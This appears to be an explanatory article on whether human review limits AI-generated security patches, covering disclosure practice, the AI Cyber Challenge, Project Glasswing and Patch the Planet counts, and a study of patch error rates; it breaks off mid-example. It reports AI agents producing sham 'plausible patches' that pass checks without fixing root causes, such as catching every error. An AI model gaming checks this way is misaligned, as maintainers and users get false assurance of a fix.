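# Human review capacity and machine-generated security patches

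## What stands between a machine-generated patch and a safe release?

A software vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to do harm, for instance to read private data or run programs on someone else's computer. Developers fix it with a patch, a change to the program's code. In open-source projects, anyone may read the code and propose changes, but the project's maintainers decide which changes to accept. Many maintainers are unpaid volunteers.

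AI systems can now search large bodies of code for vulnerabilities and write patches for them, often within an hour. Such a patch counts as machine-generated whether or not a person looked at it before submitting it. It must go through the same stages as a human-written patch, and most of those stages need a competent reader. A project's review capacity is the amount of competent reading it can do in a given time.

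### From finding to installed fix

Take an invented example. A small library in the C programming language opens image files, and many other programs rely on it. Each file contains a table of colours, three bytes per colour, and a number that gives the length of the table. The library has room for 256 colours:

```c
uint8_t  table[768];             /* room for 256 colours */
uint16_t n = read_u16(file);     /* number of colours, as given in the file */
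read_bytes(file, table, n * 3);  /* nothing checks that n is at most 256 */
```

If a file gives the number as 300, the library writes 900 bytes into a 768-byte space. The extra bytes overwrite whatever is next in memory, and an attacker who chooses them well may take control of the program. This is called a memory-safety bug. C programs are prone to such bugs because the language leaves it to the programmer to check that data fits.

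A security company's AI agent reads the code and flags the third line. This is only a finding, a suspected vulnerability that nobody has confirmed. It may be false, because another function may already reject such files. Someone else may also have reported it already. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide for maintainers and security researchers, describes a dozen people reporting the same problem to a project at around the same time.

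The maintainers then triage the finding by deciding whether it is real, whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, and how serious it is. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that this takes one to eight hours per report, and warn that AI tools tend to overrate severity. Taesoo Kim, who builds bug-finding systems at Microsoft, says in the company's *From research to reality* that developers often first respond to a report by saying the program is meant to behave that way.

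To settle such arguments, someone has to trigger the bug. They build the library with a sanitizer, instrumentation that makes a running program report memory errors, and open an image that declares 300 colours. If the sanitizer reports a write past the end of the table, the image is a proof of concept. This test can miss a real bug. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for automatic bug-finding and patching systems, one flaw in the Linux component systemd crashed the program only on the second run. *SoK*, a study of the contest by its organisers and several finalists (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), reports that systems that ran each input only once discarded valid proofs of concept.

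Diagnosis comes next, and a program often fails far from the mistake that caused the failure. Without a sanitizer, the image library might crash much later, in a drawing routine that reads the overwritten memory. A developer in a hurry could add a check there, which would stop that crash but leave the overflow in place. Suppose also that a second function, for animated images, reads its colour table with the same check missing. A root-cause fix removes the underlying flaw, here in both functions, rather than blocking one way of reaching it.

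The agent now proposes adding one line, `if (n > 256) n = 256;`, just before the read. This stops the crash, but the file still holds 300 colours. The library reads 256 of them and treats the remaining 132 bytes as the start of the picture, so the image comes out garbled.

In review, a person reads the change and judges whether the project should accept it. A reviewer who knows the file format would probably spot the 132 bytes, but a tired one would see a sensible-looking limit and approve it. A maintainer then merges the patch into the project's main code, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the hole was. Ordinary users don't get the fix until the maintainers publish a release, a numbered version for general use, so attackers have this information before users have a fix.

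Many systems stay on old versions for years, so Linux distributions and product makers copy the fix back into the versions they ship. If the fix limits a file to 256 colours but the version from five years ago has room for only 128, the fix compiles there without an error but leaves the vulnerability open for every count above 128. A count of 300, for example, is only reduced to 256, which is still too many.

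Finally, users have to install the patched version. Public tallies often leave out this step. The AI company Anthropic publishes running counts of the findings it has reported, and its category "patched upstream" means that a patch has landed in the original project after the report, but not necessarily in the products and distributions that copy its code. A flaw in that category may therefore still be open on many machines.

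### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day window

For a serious bug, most of these stages happen in private. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainers first, keeps the details secret while they prepare a fix, and then publishes them.

For example, reporters file security problems in curl, a widely used tool and library for transferring data over networks, on a restricted platform that only a few trusted people can read. Someone on the security team acknowledges the report, and the team investigates and either accepts it or explains why not. The team keeps only high and critical flaws private. If the severity is low or medium, it asks the reporter to use the public issue tracker or, preferably, to submit a pull request, a proposed code change that the project can review and merge.

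For those, the team works in a private branch, a separate copy of the code, and drafts an advisory. It warns the Linux distributions at most seven days before the release, the longest period of secrecy allowed on their mailing list. No more than 48 hours before the release, it merges the fix into the public code, then uses the remaining hours for final tests and reviews.

Only the reporter and the security team can discuss and fix a curl flaw while it is private, whereas anyone can help with a public one. The most important patches therefore have the smallest pool of reviewers.

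curl's procedure contains no 90-day clock. That clock belongs to the finder. Its best-known form comes from Google Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used software: the vendor has 90 days to fix the bug, after which the team publishes the details whether or not a patch exists. If the fix arrives in time, users get a further 30 days to install it before publication. A vendor that needs slightly longer may ask for 14 extra days, and if attackers are already using the flaw the 90 days shrink to seven.

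The disclosure deadline was meant to put pressure on slow vendors. Google Project Zero (2019) counted 1,867 issues fixed within the deadline or the grace period and 60 that it disclosed without a patch, a success rate of 96.9 percent. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team also publishes the affected product's name and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but not what the flaw is. The team hopes that makers of downstream products will then be ready to adopt the fix sooner.

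Such deadlines suit a vendor with paid staff. They work less well when one AI system can send a volunteer project dozens of reports in a week, and the AI companies have set different terms. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and after 45 days for the rest, or when a patch is released if that is sooner. It also aims to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them. VulnCheck, a vulnerability-tracking company, quoted a version with a 90-day limit, so the terms have changed at least once. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, publication usually waits for the maintainer's consent.

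### What it takes to trust a patch

Assurance means having evidence that a patch closes the flaw, leaves everything else working, and introduces no new flaws. Automatic checks provide part of the evidence for each of these, and a competent reviewer adds something different to each.

Anybody can rerun the proof of concept to check whether a patch closes the flaw, but that tests only one input. A reviewer also asks what other inputs reach the same mistake and whether it occurs elsewhere, as it does in the animated-image function. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in Mongoose, a networking library, where the build compiled one large merged source file but the crash reports pointed to the separate files it was made from. The AI agents patched the separate files and missed the merged one.

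Checking that everything else still works falls mostly to the project's test suite, which catches regressions, things that worked before a change and no longer work after it, but only where somebody thought to write a test. In another of the study's cases, an agent had to patch Apache Commons Compress, a Java library, to stop malicious archives from writing files outside their own folder. Its patch rewrote relative links inside an archive as absolute ones, when the right fix was to check the links and leave them unchanged. The patch blocked the attack and passed the tests, but the links in a harmless archive would have broken if someone unpacked it and then moved the folder.

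Here the reviewer contributes knowledge of what the software is meant to do. The image library could refuse a file with 300 colours, or it could skip the surplus and show the picture anyway, and either change would fix the vulnerability. But a maintainer may remember that a popular photo viewer needs to open damaged files, a requirement that no test covers because no earlier change has threatened it. Some of this knowledge is technical. Correct patches to the network analyser Wireshark had to distinguish packet lengths that the sender had merely stated from lengths that the program had verified, and the agents confused the two.

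A patch can introduce flaws of its own. Zhang and colleagues found one that removed a memory-freeing call, causing a leak, and another whose extra `break` statement cut off part of an encoding routine. Reviewers look for such flaws by reading the code around the change to check, for example, what frees the memory and what happens if the function now returns early. Sanitizers and tests also catch some of these flaws if a test runs the changed path.

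### How an AI agent produces a patch

An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it search files, edit them and run commands. Zhang and colleagues found that all seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge had arrived at much the same patching loop.

The agent starts from a crash. It runs the proof of concept, collects the sanitizer's report and the list of functions active when the program failed, and searches for the code involved. Then it forms a hypothesis about the cause, perhaps that `n` comes straight from the file and nothing limits it. It edits the code, rebuilds the program, and reruns the proof of concept to see whether the crash is gone. Then it runs the project's tests. If any step fails, the agent adds the error message to the model's input and tries a different edit or hypothesis.

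The finalists varied this a good deal. In four systems, one component worked out the cause before another wrote any code. Most tried the patch against several crashing inputs before submitting it. Three had a language model judge the patch, and two briefly fuzzed the patched program, running it on many generated inputs to see whether it misbehaved. Engineering limits also mattered. The winning system allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and just building Wireshark could use up most of that.

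The loop is only as reliable as the check that ends it. Engineers use the term "oracle" for whatever decides whether a program's behaviour is right or wrong, and the loop's main oracle is the crashing input. Team Atlanta, which won the contest, therefore describes a patch that passes this check as only "likely correct". The team gives examples of sham fixes that would also pass, such as wrapping the entry point of a Java program in code that catches every error and carries on. A patch that passes every check applied to it but may still be wrong is called a plausible patch. The one-line limit in the image library is a plausible patch if no test file has an oversized colour table.

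Three finalists' systems also wrote some patches for suspected flaws without a crashing input. This can help with flaws that are easy to see and hard to trigger, but it removes the main way to check whether a patch works. The teams limited how many such patches they submitted.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

This contest contributed a lot to today's tools. The US defence research agency DARPA ran it from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025. Each finalist's system ran for about 143 hours with no human help, on a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in code from real open-source projects, including curl and Wireshark.

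According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent at the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them. All 11 patches were for Java programs and none for C, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Zhang and colleagues, working from the competition database, count 25 real flaws and 12 patched.

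Teams submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average. DARPA publicised a cost of about $152 per task, but according to the presentation, that figure averages over successes of every kind, including those that only proved a flaw exists. Total spending was $359,000, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws, planted and real, that at least one team patched, although seven teams were often doing the same work in parallel. These results come from the models of mid-2025, and Zhang and colleagues note a jump in capability in early 2026.

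DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) was an early attempt to define a good patch. It required that a patch apply cleanly, build and pass the functional tests, some of which the organisers wrote. The patch also had to stop every crashing input for the flaw, including those from rival teams and the organisers, so a fix tailored to one input would probably fail. The guide banned what it called "Superman defenses", such as fixing a memory-freeing bug by never freeing any memory.

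A patch earned up to 6 points, three times the value of a proof that the flaw exists. The value fell steadily to 3 by the deadline. Wrong and duplicate submissions reduced a team's total for each challenge through a multiplier,

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. The penalty is mild. A team with half its submissions wrong keeps about 94 percent of its points, whereas in a working project somebody would have had to read the wrong half.

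In the contest, too, people made the final judgement on patches. The guide provided for human review after the round, and *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winning team's patching system, confirms that the organisers checked submitted patches by hand, so a merely plausible patch was not enough. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, several of the winners have since joined Microsoft and built its scanning system. The finalists also released their own systems as open source.

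Zhang and colleagues later gave the same 63 planted flaws to two simpler patching agents, one of them Anthropic's general coding tool Claude Code. Model fees were about $120 for Claude Code and $222 for the other agent. Checking the patches by hand took a person-week for each agent.

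## Is human review where the fixes get stuck?

Zhang and colleagues spent a person-week checking each agent's patches, which suggests that human review is the bottleneck for fixes. Anthropic has the most findings to report of any company, and on its public dashboard it calls "independent human triage and review" the rate-limiting step (Anthropic, 2026). But it is referring to the security researchers who check findings before anyone tells the maintainers. Review of a proposed patch comes several stages later.

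What would help depends on where fixes get stuck. If finished patches are waiting for review, projects need more reviewers or better automatic checks. If findings are waiting for confirmation, or confirmed flaws are waiting for a decision on a fix, faster patch review would change little. Two programmes publish counts by stage: Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and Patch the Planet, which the security firm Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI.

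### Project Glasswing, stage by stage

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders can measure only this open-source part, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products without reporting to the same list.

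Anthropic (2026) published its first full set of counts on 22 May. The latest set dates from 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after triage | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that triage | 1,129 | 3,225 |
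| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct, unreviewed crash or suspected flaw that the model produced. Six outside firms try to reproduce each candidate they receive, judge its severity, and write a report if it is real. Other candidates go to maintainers without this check, often because the maintainers have asked for all of them.

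The largest queue in November was the roughly 28,000 candidates, three-quarters of the total, that had neither gone through a firm's triage nor gone to a maintainer. In October, Anthropic described itself in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". About 4,100 more findings had passed the firms' check but had not gone out as checked reports. Some of these are real bugs that somebody else had already reported, so they don't need another report. Others are waiting because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to send them.

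Maintainers also have a backlog. As far as Anthropic knew, they had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings, about 12 percent. At least 3,000 reports had received a reply but no known patch.

The table has no row for patches that have been written but not yet reviewed. An acknowledged finding might have a finished fix awaiting review, or the maintainer might have done no work on it since replying. Glasswing's counts show that fixes are getting stuck both before and after the report, but not whether patch review is the reason.

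### Anthropic's reasons for the low patch count

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), has separate figures for the most serious flaws. The model rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates high or critical. The outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6 percent) as real and 1,094 (62.4 percent) as high or critical.

Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had another 827 confirmed and ready to report, more than the 455 still waiting for maintainers to patch them.

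Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, a step that comes before review. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a high or critical bug at two weeks, but that average can include only bugs already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count. It was still early in the 90-day disclosure window. Some projects fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to use Claude to search for those patches and probably misses some. Its reports were also adding work to an overloaded system, even at what it considered a slow pace.

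By November, every report sent by 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches known by then were for those 1,596 early reports, which is surely too generous, three in five would still have no known patch. Anthropic has since removed many duplicates from its totals, which would shrink the 1,596 by an unknown amount and improve the ratio. Even so, the 90-day window can explain only part of the gap.

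### How many findings still need a fix?

People have argued publicly about the undercounting. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, compares the dashboard with Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists each finding the company has reported or plans to report. An entry starts as little more than a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. The hash doesn't reveal those details, but anyone can use it later to check that Anthropic hasn't changed them. The project's name and the type of bug appear only when the disclosure window closes.

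In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported that Anthropic had 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, across 113 projects, while the dashboard listed 421 as patched. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixed entries in the ledger, only 15 more, and called the result "a staggering failure".

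Over the same two months the dashboard's figure rose by 208, to 629. Cornelißen compared the two sources and found both numbers accurate. The 629 covers every reported flaw that maintainers are known to have fixed, whether or not they answered the report, and the 217 are the ones whose ledger entries are marked "fixed". The ledger probably lags because its entries stay closed until the disclosure window ends. Garrity has also found 442 entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, that he can attribute to Anthropic, which suggests that 217 is too low.

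VulnCheck also seems to have misread the duplicates, which rose in the ledger from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own, but Garrity took the rise to mean that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic says that many of these duplicates had already gone to maintainers. That may be worse for maintainers than being told of a flaw someone else had found, because the same sender had reported the same bug twice and somebody had to notice the repeat.

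Garrity's worry about delay has some support. He found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its November post with an advertisement, as Cornelißen notes. He runs a small AI scanning service himself.

The dashboard totals from May, September and November fit Anthropic's explanation of overload. Maintainers patched a little over 20 of the reported flaws per week from May to September and roughly the same number from then until November, although the number of reports more than doubled in that second period. Some of the newer reports will still lead to patches, but if the people doing the work were already at their limit, one would expect the rate of patching to stay steady while reports grew quickly.

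In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) raised a more basic doubt. He observed in June that almost none of the flaws had patches, called the data "fishy", and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Some details have since come out as disclosure windows closed. His doubt still raises the possibility, which the funnel obscures, that many findings have no patch because they don't need one.

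Anthropic's rate of 94.2 percent true positives doesn't rule this out. It covers only the 6,376 findings that the firms checked, about 17 percent of the total, and a bug counts as a true positive even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because the faulty code isn't normally reachable.

Maintainers also disagree with the severity ratings. The outside firms rated 76 percent of the findings they checked high or critical, almost exactly the share that Claude did. Garrity found that among findings with a maintainer's rating, Claude had rated 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. The two sets of findings differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that the maintainer still has to decide how serious a bug is after a firm has checked whether it exists. Anthropic's explanation is that projects often have severity rules that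 Claude doesn't know about.

The clearest case is curl, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities and nine were still awaiting assessment. These reports came from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which sends findings without any human check to projects that sign up for them, so they are weak evidence about the findings that the firms have confirmed.

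Anthropic has reported 4,458 findings that remain unpatched. Apart from flaws it has yet to report, this is an upper limit on the number of missing fixes, because many of the findings don't need a security fix. The remaining work on those is triage to establish that, and reviewers will never receive a patch for them.

### Patch the Planet and the unwritten fixes

Patch the Planet publishes a count of patches awaiting review. Under this programme, Trail of Bits assigns engineers to work with maintainers, uses AI models to search the code, and tries to send fixes along with the findings. The programme covered 19 projects in its first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*.

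A later, undated dashboard from Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. It shows 1,357 as "reported + confirmed", 213 with a proposed fix still open in the original project, and 466 with a fix merged.

The dashboard does not define these categories, but they seem not to overlap, because the three numbers add up to exactly 2,036. They also can't be running totals like those Anthropic publishes. Every merged fix was once open, so a running total of open fixes would be at least 466, not 213. On this reading, 213 finished patches are waiting for a decision, while more than six times as many bugs have no public patch.

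The 1,357 is probably too high as a count of bugs that need a fix. The total of 2,036 includes reports closed during triage, which have no separate category, so most of them are presumably in the 1,357. If projects had rejected reports at the rate that curl rejected Anthropic's unchecked ones, 19 in 34, about 1,140 of the 2,036 would be closed. Only some 220 bugs would be waiting for a fix, about as many as have a patch under review. Such a high rate seems unlikely because engineers at Trail of Bits screen the findings before sending them, but the firm doesn't publish the actual rejection rate.

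Several of the projects handle security reports privately, so some of the 1,357 bugs counted as having no patch may have one under private review. More than 570 of those bugs would need to have such a patch before patches under review outnumbered bugs without one. Bugs without a patch are therefore probably still the larger group, but the ratio is at most six to one.

In the first week, Trail of Bits opened 64 pull requests, and maintainers had merged 37 (58 percent) by the time it published its account. It also filed 51 issues, which describe a problem but may not include a fix, and 19 of those (37 percent) had already been closed with a fix. The comparison is rough, because the pull requests included new tests and build checks, which are easier to accept than a change to security code. Still, there is no sign in these figures that finished patches waited longer than issues did.

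The number of fixes also varies widely between projects. More than 200 entries on the dashboard's list of fixes are for Scapy, a Python tool for building and reading network packets, compared with about 20 for curl. Many of the Scapy entries describe much the same problem in different network protocols: a truncated message stops the program from reading any further traffic. A maintainer who understands one such fix can check the next more quickly. The 466 merged fixes therefore don't show that a typical project could handle hundreds.

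The review queue may also be short partly because senders hold patches back. If Trail of Bits waits until a project is ready for its patches, its dashboard will never show many open fixes. And since a model can often write a patch within an hour, somebody could produce candidate fixes for most of the 1,357 bugs in a few days. Those bugs would then move to the next column of the dashboard, and maintainers would have to check somebody else's fixes instead of deciding how to fix the bugs themselves, which may take less time but is still work for the same people.

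Trail of Bits says that most of the effort in security work now comes after finding the bug. This includes confirming the flaw, rating its severity correctly, writing a patch that a maintainer will accept, and coordinating the disclosure. Maintainer review is implied, but it is one task among several.

### Teams that fix their own code

Companies with paid developers appear to get through these stages much faster. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. According to the May update, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with it in the first three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

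The gap partly reflects what each number covers. Anthropic gives no severities for the 2,100, doesn't say how many companies they come from, and reports no outside check that the patches work. It knows how many findings it has sent to open-source projects but hasn't published how many its customers received, so the share that customers fixed can't be calculated. That share can't be calculated for the Glasswing partners either, because Anthropic said they had found more than 10,000 high or critical vulnerabilities after a month but not how many of those they had fixed.

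Earlier in the year, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser from two weeks of searching with an older Claude model, 14 of them high-severity. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 for a single release, Firefox 150. Because Mozilla also shipped the fixes, the 271 figure counts vulnerabilities that went through every step from discovery to release.

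Large vendors are also shipping more patches. According to Anthropic's update, a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number, Microsoft warned that its patch releases would keep getting larger for some time, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic chose these examples to show that its programme works, and none of them shows how good the patches are.

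Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure. Owning the code removes several delays. *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a process in which a developer sees the finding with its likely severity and steps to reproduce it, then opens the proposed patch in a coding tool to work on it. The company doesn't have to convince an outside maintainer that the bug is real, and a manager can assign people to the fix. A company's patch still needs a competent reviewer, so owning the code would help less if review were the only thing that took time.

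Outside reports are a problem even for companies with paid staff. CyberScoop describes companies struggling with a surge of AI-generated submissions to their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. But according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), the problem is much bigger for open-source projects than for a Microsoft or a Google, because volunteers are few and have limited time.

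Volunteers can still fix flaws quickly. In the first week of Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits privately reported several flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers. One let a cookie regain a wider scope after a program saved and reloaded it. In another, the library applied size limits only after it had stored the attacker's data. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours, seven of them in one five-hour period.

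The maintainers wrote those fixes themselves, so they didn't have to evaluate a stranger's patch, and the reports came from engineers who had already filtered out false alarms. The workload was also manageable, with eight related bugs in code they knew well. The case shows that a volunteer project can move as fast as a company when someone else has done the triage, though not that it could do so every week. We also can't infer from the speed how thoroughly anyone read the changes.

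### Fixed in the main code, missing from the release

A patch can still get stuck after it is merged. Projects often keep a separate branch for each version they support, and someone has to copy the fix from the main code into each one, which developers call backporting. In the image library, a maintainer might merge the colour-table fix into the main code and then publish the next release from a branch that doesn't have it.

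In an interview with Josh Bressers, Roi Nisimi of the security company Orca Security describes scanning public projects for security fixes that are in the main code but missing from the latest release (Bressers, 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). He says the scans found thousands of these gaps, some involving serious flaws in well-known projects. He gave this figure in conversation, and his employer sells security products. He also doesn't say how many of the gaps an attacker could exploit.

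All of these fixes had passed review, but the maintainers then failed to backport them to other supported versions. By his account, they usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, since the note attached to the change often cited the security advisory. Backporting is largely manual because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Some projects had created a "backport" label for pull requests but never used it, and in others the automation didn't work properly. People in small teams also spend most of their time on features.

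A fix that reaches the right branch may still have to wait for the next scheduled release. *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) describes how developers usually add security patches to a stable branch and publish new versions from it at regular intervals.

Delay at this stage has become more dangerous. The fix is already public, and an attacker can find a gap from the same note Nisimi used. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working attacks, which makes secrecy before a release less useful and fast releases more important. A project that speeds up its reviews without speeding up its releases would publish more of these clues.

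Anthropic's patch count may include some fixes that are not yet in any version users can install. The dashboard describes the 629 as released fixes, but its glossary requires only that a patch has landed.

Installation is even slower. Orca Security, a security vendor, reports that 46 percent of organisations remain exposed to Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java logging library, years after it became public. The fix has been available all that time, so nothing reviewers do now would reduce that percentage.

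### Which step limits which kind of project

For a company that scans other people's code, the bottleneck is triaging findings before disclosing them. Anthropic passes some of that work on to projects by letting them opt in to a fast track of unreviewed reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the fast track is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of high and critical severity.

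Triage is also the bottleneck for volunteer projects that receive unchecked reports. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and said that some now get hundreds at once. Aniszczyk and colleagues allow one to eight hours to triage each report, so 200 reports would take one person five to forty weeks of full-time work. In the experience of curl's developers, fixing a confirmed flaw is the quick part.

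When someone else checks the findings first, the bottleneck is choosing and writing the fix. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down complained of this, and it is the most likely explanation for most of Patch the Planet's 1,357. Projects that receive checked findings can make good progress if the numbers stay small. Cornelißen's service has sent 120 checked findings to 15 projects, and he says they have fixed 80 percent. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a similar pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, which reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

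Patch review is the bottleneck for a project that receives finished fixes faster than its maintainers can read them. The only direct count of such a queue here is the 213 open fixes in Patch the Planet, which are the smallest group on that dashboard. More projects will reach this point as senders attach a patch to every report. For companies that own their code and projects that support many versions, the harder part may come after the merge, when they have to backport the fix, release it and get users to install it.

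In a volunteer project, the same two or three people often do all of these jobs. If they spend an afternoon showing that a report is false, nobody reviews patches that afternoon, even if the pull request queue is short.

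## How often are machine-generated security patches wrong?

The review time a patch needs depends partly on how likely it is to be wrong. Published error rates range from about one patch in ten to three in four. Most of that variation comes from how hard the flaws were, how much help the model had, and which patches the researchers counted. A rate that covers every attempt includes patches that don't compile, which no maintainer would need to read.

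### The FLAWED study

One widely reported set of figures comes from *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), by Off-by-1 Labs, the research unit of the password manager company 1Password. The lab published the work in August under the name FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects") and revised it in October.

The researchers picked six vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the message broker Apache ActiveMQ, the AI framework Spring AI and Google's coding tool Gemini CLI. A complete fix for any of them required changes in several files, functions or code paths. Keith Hoodlet, a co-author, said in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that the team wanted flaws serious enough for defenders to rush a fix. The flaws also had to be less than two months old,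 so that the models were unlikely to have seen the real fixes in training.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, 20 for every combination of three environment configurations and nine prompts. Some prompts gave correct information about the cause and the fix, and others gave wrong information, as a mistaken bug report might. Of the 6,480 total attempts, the researchers excluded 400 in which the model had searched for the project's published fix. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, gives the full breakdown of the remaining 6,080.

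| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixes the flaw and changes nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixes the flaw but wrongly changes other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Does not fix the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixes the flaw but adds a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Does not fix the flaw and adds a new vulnerability | 2.1% |

1Password gives a combined figure of 53.9 percent for the last three rows, slightly more than the sum of their separate shares. The patches in the second row had problems such as rejecting valid input along with malicious input. Before the experiment, the researchers expected more than 67 percent of patches to be clean.

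An attempt cost between two and three dollars on average, and one in four produced a clean patch, so a clean patch cost roughly $10. That figure doesn't include the time of the person who had to work out which patches were clean. 1Password stresses that the success rate varied widely between the six vulnerabilities, but its article doesn't give a rate for each.

The clean share rose to 31 percent when the prompt contained only vetted, correct information and fell to 15 percent when it contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. These two figures may not measure the same thing. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reported the August results as 65.0 percent with correct guidance, 50.4 percent with none and 15.2 percent with wrong guidance. Those seem to be rates for fixing the flaw at all, whether or not the patch caused damage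 elsewhere. If October's 15 percent is the same figure as August's 15.2, the clean share under wrong guidance must be lower than 15 percent.

Underhill adds that the models often kept following a wrong instruction even when their own test runs contradicted it. A maintainer who guesses at the cause in a prompt may therefore get a worse patch than one who doesn't guess.

In its October revision, 1Password kept the headline rates but changed its conclusions. In August, it concluded that a skilled engineer who knows the code must still review machine-generated patches, and that today's models can patch only "a narrow subset" of the kinds of flaw they can find. The revised article emphasizes the quality of the information a model receives. 1Password now acknowledges feedback that its constraints, which included default tool settings and cost limits, may have hurt the models' performance. It leaves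 open whether stronger verification would change the results. Hoodlet is not an author of the October changes.

The 26 percent is the success rate on flaws chosen for their difficulty, with tools on their ordinary settings and some misleading prompts mixed in. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of all machine-generated patches that work.

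The grading is also unreliable. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile flyingpenguin blog post that cites the original paper section by section, points out that the two models being tested also graded the patches. Their grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9 percent of the time. In the Linux case, 248 patches contained an off-by-one error (a limit or count that is wrong by one), and the graders caught the error in only 24. The kernel maintainers had made the same mistake in their first fix, and the researchers had told the graders to treat that fix as correct.

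If the graders passed as clean all 224 of the patches they missed, the clean share would drop from 26 to about 22 percent. On this evidence, the models did worse than 1Password reported, at least on that flaw, though the blog post calls the study false. The post's better objection is that nobody asked human developers to fix the same six flaws under the same conditions for comparison.

### Blocking an attack without fixing the cause

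The Spring AI case shows why grading is difficult. Spring AI helps Java developers add AI features to their programs, and its SimpleVectorStore component can search stored documents by label, for example for those whose country is the UK. The component turns such a request into a line of SpEL, Spring's expression language, and evaluates it. In simplified form:

```
#metadata['country'] == 'UK'
```

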